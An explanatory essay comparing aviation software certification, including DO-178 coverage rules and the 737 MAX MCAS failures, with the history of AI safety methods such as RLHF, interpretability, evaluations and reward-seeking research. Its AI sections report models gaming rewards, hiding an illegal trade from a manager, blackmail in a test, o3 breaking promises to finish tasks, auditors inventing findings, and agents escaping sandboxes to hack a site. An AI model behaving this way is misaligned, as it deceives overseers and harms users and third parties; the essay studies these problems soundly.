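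An objective typically requires the company to show that one stage of the work agrees with the stage before it. Engineers turn the aircraft's needs into software requirements, break those into more detailed ones, and write the code. Reviewers check each step, and testers check the finished program against both sets of requirements. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on this verification as on the rest of development.

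Independence has a narrow meaning here. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* explains that someone other than the author, or a qualified software tool, must do the check. The checker can work for the same company and have the same manager as the author. This is closer to the British rule for simple bridges than to the rule for complex ones, which requires a check by a separate organisation.

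### A coverage rule worked through

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For Level A software, DO-178 requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Chilenski, who worked for Boeing, and Miller explain in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994) that engineers needed a thorough way to test complicated logic.

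Suppose a program sounds an alarm when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the landing gear is up, B that the aircraft is low, and C that a pilot has pressed the test button. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | on |
| FTF | false | true | false | off |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |
| TFT | true | false | true | on |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different results, so A matters. Likewise, TTF and TFF show that B matters, and TFF and TFT show that C matters. If a programmer had typed "or" between A and B by mistake, FTF would turn the alarm on and reveal the error.

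Testing every combination of three true-or-false conditions would take eight tests. But Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that some aircraft software contains decisions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent inputs, there are about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

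Such decisions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues describe five airborne units in which about 81 percent of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition. The rules are weaker at Level B, where tests must make each decision come out both true and false, and at Level C, where they only have to run every statement.

Testers have to derive their tests from the requirements instead of from the code. If some code never runs during the tests, either the tests are incomplete or the programmer added code that nobody asked for. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby reports a suggestion that the rule's real benefit is to make companies write very detailed requirements, which they need to achieve full coverage. MC/DC can't show that a requirement is sensible. If the alarm should also sound when the gear is down but not locked, and the requirement omits this,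 all four tests will pass and the aircraft will still be unsafe.

### A good record that nobody can fully explain

In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) reports that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because of a software failure. Holloway adds in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that software has prevented many deaths, notably through Bateman's later terrain warnings.

These statements cover code that did not meet its specification, but not code that correctly implemented a bad one. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Its software would not let the pilots use reverse thrust or the wing spoilers until it detected that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and about nine seconds passed before the braking systems began to work. It ran off the end of the runway, and two people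 died. The software had followed its rule for recognising a landing, but the rule did not account for a landing like this one.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. She criticises safety standards for concentrating on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly. Holloway and Graydon reply, in effect, that DO-178 was never meant to ensure safety on its own. It treats correct software as safe only on the assumption that a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements and level. Both points are sound, and together they mean that DO-178 cannot make up for a poor safety assessment.

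It is harder to decide whether the standard deserves credit for the low number of coding failures. Daniels found no public experimental data on whether it works, and warned that the industry might stop doing something essential without realising it. When members of the DO-178C committee tried to write down the reasons for the objectives, they agreed that nearly all were necessary but often disagreed about why.

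The record could also be due to airliners' backup systems, trained pilots, and manufacturers' tendency to reuse designs that have worked. Rushby notes in *Explaining Software Certification* that trains and nuclear power stations have also avoided a major disaster caused by software. Those industries use different standards, so the details of DO-178 may matter less than careful development in general.

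Rushby also suspected that certification depends on a safety culture that no standard describes. He cited an August 2005 incident in which a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth. A software error had let the aircraft use data from a sensor that had failed years before. The pilots regained control and landed safely, which shows that fatal accident records can miss serious coding errors.

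The record is also too short to prove that the one-in-a-billion target has been met, for the reason Downer gives. The kind of error the standard makes companies look for rarely causes crashes, so the standard has probably helped, but no comparison exists to show how much.

### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA approves aircraft, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part. Since the middle of the twentieth century, it has let some company employees decide on its behalf whether their own employer's designs meet federal rules.

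Under the older system, the FAA chose these engineers and they reported to it directly. In 2005 the agency created Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs its own certification unit and selects the members. Boeing's unit began work in 2009. By the time of the MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen.

The main argument for delegation is that the people who know a design best are usually the ones who work on it. Delegation also saves money and time. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Airliners became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on company engineers, so delegation doesn't prevent safety from improving.

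The argument against it is that these engineers depend on the company for pay and promotion. They may hesitate to delay a project their colleagues are working on, and the regulator may lose the expertise it needs to question them. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when the shuttle programme paid for their services.

### How MCAS changed

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of the A320. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was very high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose up further. Federal rules require the controls to feel heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall.

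Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, a flight control software function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The original version worked only during unusual high-speed manoeuvres. To activate, it needed signals of both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong force from the manoeuvre. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

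In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions, removed the requirement for a high g-force, and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. A single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, could now activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the tail and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down again after five seconds.

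### What Boeing assumed and who knew

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that this rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would but did not reproduce a failed sensor, which would also set off several other warnings.

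Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2015, a Boeing engineer also asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misfire.

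Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Forkner later wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

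The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS. Key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the change.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous day, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

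The Boeing 737 MAX's display software was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most of the aircraft the warning did not work unless the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing discovered in 2017 that the software did not meet its requirements and planned to correct it in 2020. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors in the 2018 Lion Air crash, because it might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. The claim that coding errors have never contributed to a fatal airline accident therefore needs at least this qualification.

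In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency had reminded pilots what to do if the stabilizer on the tail moved uncontrollably, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand at high speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

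Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training.

### What the reviews said about delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, so the FAA never assessed the whole function. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification engineers. The House committee cited an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived such pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

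Another group of experts, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, recommended in January 2020 that the FAA keep delegation and improve it. That conclusion is compatible with the harsher reviews. FAA engineers received incomplete documents, so they might have approved MCAS even if they had done all the checking themselves. But company representatives had some of the missing information and did not pass it on. The error began in Boeing's design and safety assessment, and delegation removed a chance to catch it.

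### Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control

Leveson's theory of accidents, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), fits this history well. It treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many older methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures. In STAMP, people and machines must keep a system within safe limits, so each controller needs the power to act. It also needs accurate information about what it controls and feedback when something changes, because a controller acting on wrong or outdated information can cause an accident.

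Applied to the MAX, the theory gives something like this:

| Controller | What it controlled | What was wrong with its information |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | the angle of the tail | one faulty sensor, with no comparison |
| Pilots | the aircraft | no description of MCAS before Lion Air, and several confusing alarms |
| Boeing's safety engineers | the design | an assumption about pilots that a simulator test contradicted |
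| FAA certification engineers | approval of the aircraft | documents that described a weaker MCAS |

An analyst can use the same idea before an accident. For each action, such as moving the tail, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to act, acted when it shouldn't, acted at the wrong time, or continued for too long. Asking the second and fourth questions leads directly to the case of MCAS acting on a false reading. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise classify the MAX crashes as system failures, in which parts interact in ways their designers did not expect.

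STAMP is easier to apply after a disaster, when everyone knows which information was missing. Analysts can describe almost any accident as a failure of control, so the theory's fit with the 737 MAX crashes is weak evidence for it. A fault tree, which is a simpler method, could also have caught the worst flaw. If Boeing had rated unwanted nose-down movement hazardous enough to require one, it would have shown the reliance on a single sensor with no backup. STAMP's advantage is that it also covers the safety assessment, the training decision and the regulator, which a fault tree of the aircraft would normally leave out.

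### Boeing's delegated authority after the MAX

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety information to the FAA, requires the agency to approve the individual members of a company's certification unit, and bars managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel created by the law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference but that members still had reason to fear retaliation.

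Pressure on Boeing's certification staff continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the agency said, a member of the company's certification unit decided that a 737 MAX did not comply, and another employee pressed the member to approve it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

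The FAA took back responsibility for issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In June 2025, it renewed the wider authority of Boeing's unit for three years. On September 29, it began sharing the certificate work again, with its own inspectors and Boeing's unit issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA inspect some finished aircraft directly while still delegating part of the work, but it would not reveal an unsafe requirement that every aircraft shares.

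### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch. The vulnerable computers were running a recent version of their software.

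On November 28 Airbus told airlines to fix the aircraft before their next flight, and the European regulator made this compulsory. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours to load, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Within a few days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

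Radiation acts on the hardware, so this was not a coding error that MC/DC would reveal. But the software should prevent corrupted data from moving the controls, and an approved update had made the aircraft more vulnerable. Thales, which makes the computer, said that its hardware met Airbus's specification and that it was not responsible for the software in question. The problem again arose in the interaction between two parts that different people had checked.

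Software also made the danger unusually widespread, because thousands of aircraft shared one weakness. For the same reason, most of them could be corrected over a weekend. Airbus and the regulator acted within a month of an incident that killed nobody, whereas the MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

### Who made aviation software safer

Mainstream engineers and testers find most coding errors before an aircraft flies. Official investigators diagnosed the larger failures at Warsaw and in the MAX, although people at Boeing had noticed parts of the MCAS problem years earlier. Airbus diagnosed the A320 fault itself.

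Manufacturers' engineers supplied the direct fixes, including the revised MCAS and the corrected A320 software. Manufacturers, tool makers, researchers and regulators jointly developed the methods for preventing coding errors, so these are hard to credit to any one group. Boeing engineers contributed a good deal to one of them, MC/DC, although the company's safety assessment of MCAS later failed.

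The companies' own employees do most of the checking. Under the main-job rule, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA is a safety specialist during that work, but the check is not independent as long as the engineer answers to Boeing's managers. Employees who check their own company's software have done well at comparing code with requirements, where the standard tells them what to look for. They did much worse when the safe course was to challenge a requirement that the company's sales and schedule depended on.

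Almost every manufacturer uses DO-178 because regulators do not let an airliner carry passengers without approved software. The standard is formally only one acceptable way to gain that approval.

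## Who developed the methods that make AI models safer, 2000 to 2026

Developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, train a network on text until it predicts the next word well, then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so developers cannot compare them with written requirements, as aircraft programmers can with their code. Most AI safety methods therefore either change what training produces or try to find out what it has produced.

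Safety specialists invented several of these methods, including the one that turned language models into usable chatbots. Mainstream researchers invented others and developed much of the technology that the specialists' methods rely on.

### A field that began outside machine learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI. Within a few years he decided that such a system could be disastrous if it pursued the wrong goals, and the institute turned to that problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both groups mostly produced philosophy and mathematics about a failure that had not happened yet, and most machine-learning researchers paid little attention. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

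The two communities began to mix at about that time. In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. It restated the worry as problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever it sees no mess could disable its vision.

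David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their concern more respectable, by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The tactic worked, but it also made the field's boundaries less clear. For example, the institute's other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher.

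It is hard to count the people who work on AI safety because the field has no clear boundary. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. His figures mainly cover people at organisations and teams that describe their work as AI safety, so they probably leave out many academics who work on related problems. The field has probably also grown since then.

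### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. This works well for games, where the rules define the score, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is or how graceful a movement looks.

In June 2017 the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgments, with Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Jan Leike of DeepMind as the first two authors. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. After about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. Academics had trained systems from human ratings before, but these teams made the approach work with modern neural networks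 and a practical amount of human feedback.

The team also saw a failure in which a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the hand only appeared to grasp it.

OpenAI's alignment team, led by Leike and Ryan Lowe, applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, released in early 2022. Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) treats InstructGPT's three steps as the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first step, contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.

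Next, contractors compare several answers to the same request. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

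In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher scores. The reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared, so the developers subtract a penalty for straying too far:

training score = reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and the reward model mistakenly gives a strange answer a reward of 5. If the original model would write that answer once in a million times and the new model writes it once in ten, the penalty is 0.2 × ln(100,000), or about 2.3, which leaves a training score of 2.7. An ordinary answer with a reward of 3, which the new model writes as often as the original did, has no penalty and so scores higher.

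Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Anthropic and Google were already using human feedback by then, and Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Every major commercial chatbot now uses some form of preference training. No law required companies to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They adopted it because customers wanted models that did what they asked.

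Safety specialists deserve most of the credit for RLHF, since its developers' main job was making AI pursue what people want. But they relied heavily on mainstream work. John Schulman and other OpenAI researchers had designed the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, aiming for one that learned well on any task. Academics at Stanford later found a simpler version of RLHF that needs no separate reward model.

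Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the method works because people can judge an answer more easily than they can write one. But its inventors recognised early that some tasks are too hard for people to judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate an answer so that a person could judge the argument instead.

People can also reward the wrong thing on easy tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

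### Written principles, good traits and bad data

Collecting human comparisons is slow and requires people to read a lot of unpleasant text. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of these comparisons with a list of written principles. As RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains, the model criticises and revises its own answers using questions such as whether an answer encourages violence. An AI system also uses the principles to choose between answers, and its choices replace human ones in training. The list Anthropic published in May 2023 drew on sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service.

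OpenAI researchers have tried training good behaviour more directly. They rewarded a model for showing desirable traits in realistic scenarios and found that its behaviour improved in other areas too, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. OpenAI says it does not mean these traits to settle which values an AI system should have.

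Removing bad examples from the training data often fails. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied odd habits that Gemini had picked up when it learned to imitate sample answers written by another AI model, the "teacher". These habits included confusion about the date and, in a contrived test, blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both habits, but deleting the prompts did not. Gemini was apparently absorbing the teacher's habits from answers that showed no obvious sign of them, so a filter for bad answers would miss the source.

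### Looking inside models and attacking them

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a network to try to work out how it reaches its answers. Mainstream researchers made early tools for this, such as pictures showing which parts of an image had affected a network's decision. Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI and Anthropic, did the most to turn the field into a search for the actual steps of the calculation. Olah also co-wrote the 2016 agenda. Safety teams did much of the later interpretability work.

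Researchers still disagree about which basic unit to study. Many think networks pack several unrelated concepts into each neuron, which makes neurons hard to read. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at the company Goodfire, disputes this in an essay. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined an open Chinese model and found that about 90 percent of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he is right, understanding a whole network may be much easier than most researchers have assumed, but the result comes from one model, and Africa calls the most optimistic reading highly speculative.

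Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that safety depends on interpretability. He argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the workings of a network are probably messy, so any description simple enough to understand will be too unreliable to use for controlling it. He still expects interpretability to help with diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception.

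Mainstream researchers did most of the work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave properly when someone tries to fool it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it. In 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT published the best-known defence, which is to train the network on images altered to fool it.

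Security researchers did much of the testing of safety methods. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences against inputs designed to fool neural networks, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. The inventors of those seven had made attacks harder to calculate without making the networks much harder to fool. De Havilland had made a similar mistake when it tested a Comet cabin that its engineers had accidentally strengthened. The problem is still unsolved, and chatbot researchers now face it as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

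### Tests before release and filters after it

Mainstream researchers have always tested what models can do because they want higher scores, but safety specialists began to test for dangerous abilities. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire money and computing power, and found that they could not do so reliably. The team later became METR, an independent evaluator.

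Apollo Research was founded in 2023 to evaluate models for deception, and it prepared a demonstration for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain (Apollo Research, 2024). A language model working as a simulated share trader acted on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Outside groups like Apollo don't work for the labs' managers, so their checks are more independent than those of Boeing's certification unit, but they still depend on the labs for early access to models.

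Labs increasingly use AI systems to do the testing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to make them up. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models that had no hidden bad behaviour. The resulting auditor performed roughly as well as a much larger one. Earlier research had found that the auditing systems labs use mostly fail against models deliberately trained to hide their behaviour.

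Misuse classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers while people are using a model. They draw heavily on the work of ordinary web companies, which had been filtering spam and abuse for years. In early 2025 Anthropic's safeguards researchers published classifiers trained on examples that an AI system had written from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the cost of running the model by about 24 percent and slightly increased the number of harmless requests blocked.

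Barak thinks detecting misuse matters more than refusing to help with it. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one successful jailbreak to get an answer, but has to avoid detection with every question.

### Two diagnoses from 2026

These remedies work fairly well on ordinary requests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Apollo Research similarly argued in *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of today's models cannot show how the next generation will behave, so it now mainly studies why bad behaviour develops and treats evaluations as its second priority.

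One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since InstructGPT. Lambert estimates that labs now generally use more computing power for it than for the original training on text. Much of it no longer involves people, because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is right. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

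In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. The eight researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which an OpenAI grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks.

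If the researchers had only described the grader in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested. If the documents had covered only the grader, the model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing as the grader, as happened in early trials.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

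| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often, close to 87 percent of the time, before it saw the documents. It already acted as though only finishing counted, and its behavior changed when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial questions of coding style, though the increase was unclear in some kinds of task.

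The method seems sound but imperfect. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The study is good evidence about o3 but weaker evidence about how common the problem is among models in general. The researchers also tested two open models before and after other researchers had trained them to cheat on tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. On December 4, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in the open model Olmo 3. That was a course project, and Olmo has probably had much less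 reinforcement learning than o3.

A day earlier, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues had published a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during this kind of training. Four of the seven work at Apollo and the others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made only in words. The team checked the framework in experiments on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts, for example, that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

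An invented example shows why variety could matter. Suppose that each training task strengthens a trick specific to that task by 1 unit. It also strengthens the habit of asking what the grader wants, by 0.5 units, and each of the other tasks adds 0.05 more because the habit carries over. Then:

strength of the habit = 0.5 + 0.05 × (number of tasks − 1)

With one task, the trick beats the habit 1 to 0.5. With 11 tasks they are equal, and with 101 the habit is ahead 5.5 to 1. Lambert says labs now train on about a million different environments.

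*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, similarly found that enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. But this result depended on assumptions that may be false, including that thinking about the grader improves scores on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

If these diagnoses are right, penalising cheating may not be enough, because a model can learn to cheat in ways its monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stored what a model learned from attempts in which a monitor caught it cheating in a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had not detected.

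All three teams combined lab staff with outside specialists. In the o3 study, Apollo needed OpenAI's help to test unreleased versions of the model.

### When safety work also makes a better product

RLHF helped make ChatGPT usable, and ChatGPT's success started a race to build more powerful models. Some people in the safety field therefore wonder whether RLHF, the field's most successful invention, did more harm than good. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. One of the more common answers to a question about the safety movement's mistakes was that it had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that safety researchers should favour work that improves safety without raising general abilities.

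In 2023, Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that companies would soon have developed something like it anyway, so its effect on the pace of AI was fairly small. He also argued that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could study where it fails. The first claim is plausible because much of the method already existed in 2017, but nobody can test it.

A broader defence is that companies only adopt safety work that improves their products. Barak says that safety and alignment are themselves capabilities, and that people will pay more for them as they trust AI with more important tasks. But he doesn't think the market will be enough, because institutions adapt much more slowly than AI improves. The history of engineering gives the defence some support, since steamboat owners bought the doctor pump without being told to and airlines wanted reliable engines.

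The overlap also makes progress on safety hard to measure. In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety and several universities published a study of "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, closely tracked general ability, so a lab could improve them just by building a more powerful model. Scores on tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks tracked general ability much less.

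Some newer experiments require safety to improve while general ability stays about the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked under this condition on ten problems, such as deception and flattery. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a target model. Their best methods reduced all ten kinds of failure and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So safety can improve without a large gain in ability, at least for problems that a benchmark can measure. But the work of Højmark and colleagues suggests that a model may score well on a safety benchmark only because it has learned to please graders.

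Companies sometimes adopt safety methods that don't improve the product. Anthropic began using its misuse classifiers in 2025 although they made its models more expensive to run and occasionally blocked innocent questions. But a lab that pays for such filters can lose customers to one that doesn't, as careful boiler makers lost orders to those who kept the cheaper lap joint.

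## The dispute over whether engineering history applies to AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will become safe the way jet engines did. In an early version of his argument, reported by Fortune (2023), he said that asking people to discuss AI safety today was like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented.

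In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said it would have been stupid in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners took decades of careful engineering, he said, and it was easy to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up but much harder to design a reliable one. In online posts he has added that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity.

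His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Turbojets and airliners became safe because engineers tested and refined them for decades.
2. AI is a technology like any other, and it will improve gradually enough for engineers to do the same.
3. Mistakes along the way will hurt some people but will not end humanity.
4. So AI can become safe in the same way, and nobody needs a separate science of alignment in advance.

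The history in the first premise is roughly right for engines. It is less accurate for airliners, where accident investigators, psychologists and regulators did much of the work of improving safety. TIME's editors also added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. But LeCun could credit the investigators and still say that everyone involved learned by trial and error. The dispute is about whether people will have the same chance to learn with AI.

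### What LeCun says now

LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs a company called AMI Labs, hasn't softened his view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He added that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

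That diagnosis may well be right, but it is a problem for anyone who expects builders to make AI safe. The Comet crashes were also preventable, and de Havilland's engineers didn't prevent them. If the leading labs can't build a secure sandbox, their skill at building models evidently doesn't extend to containing them.

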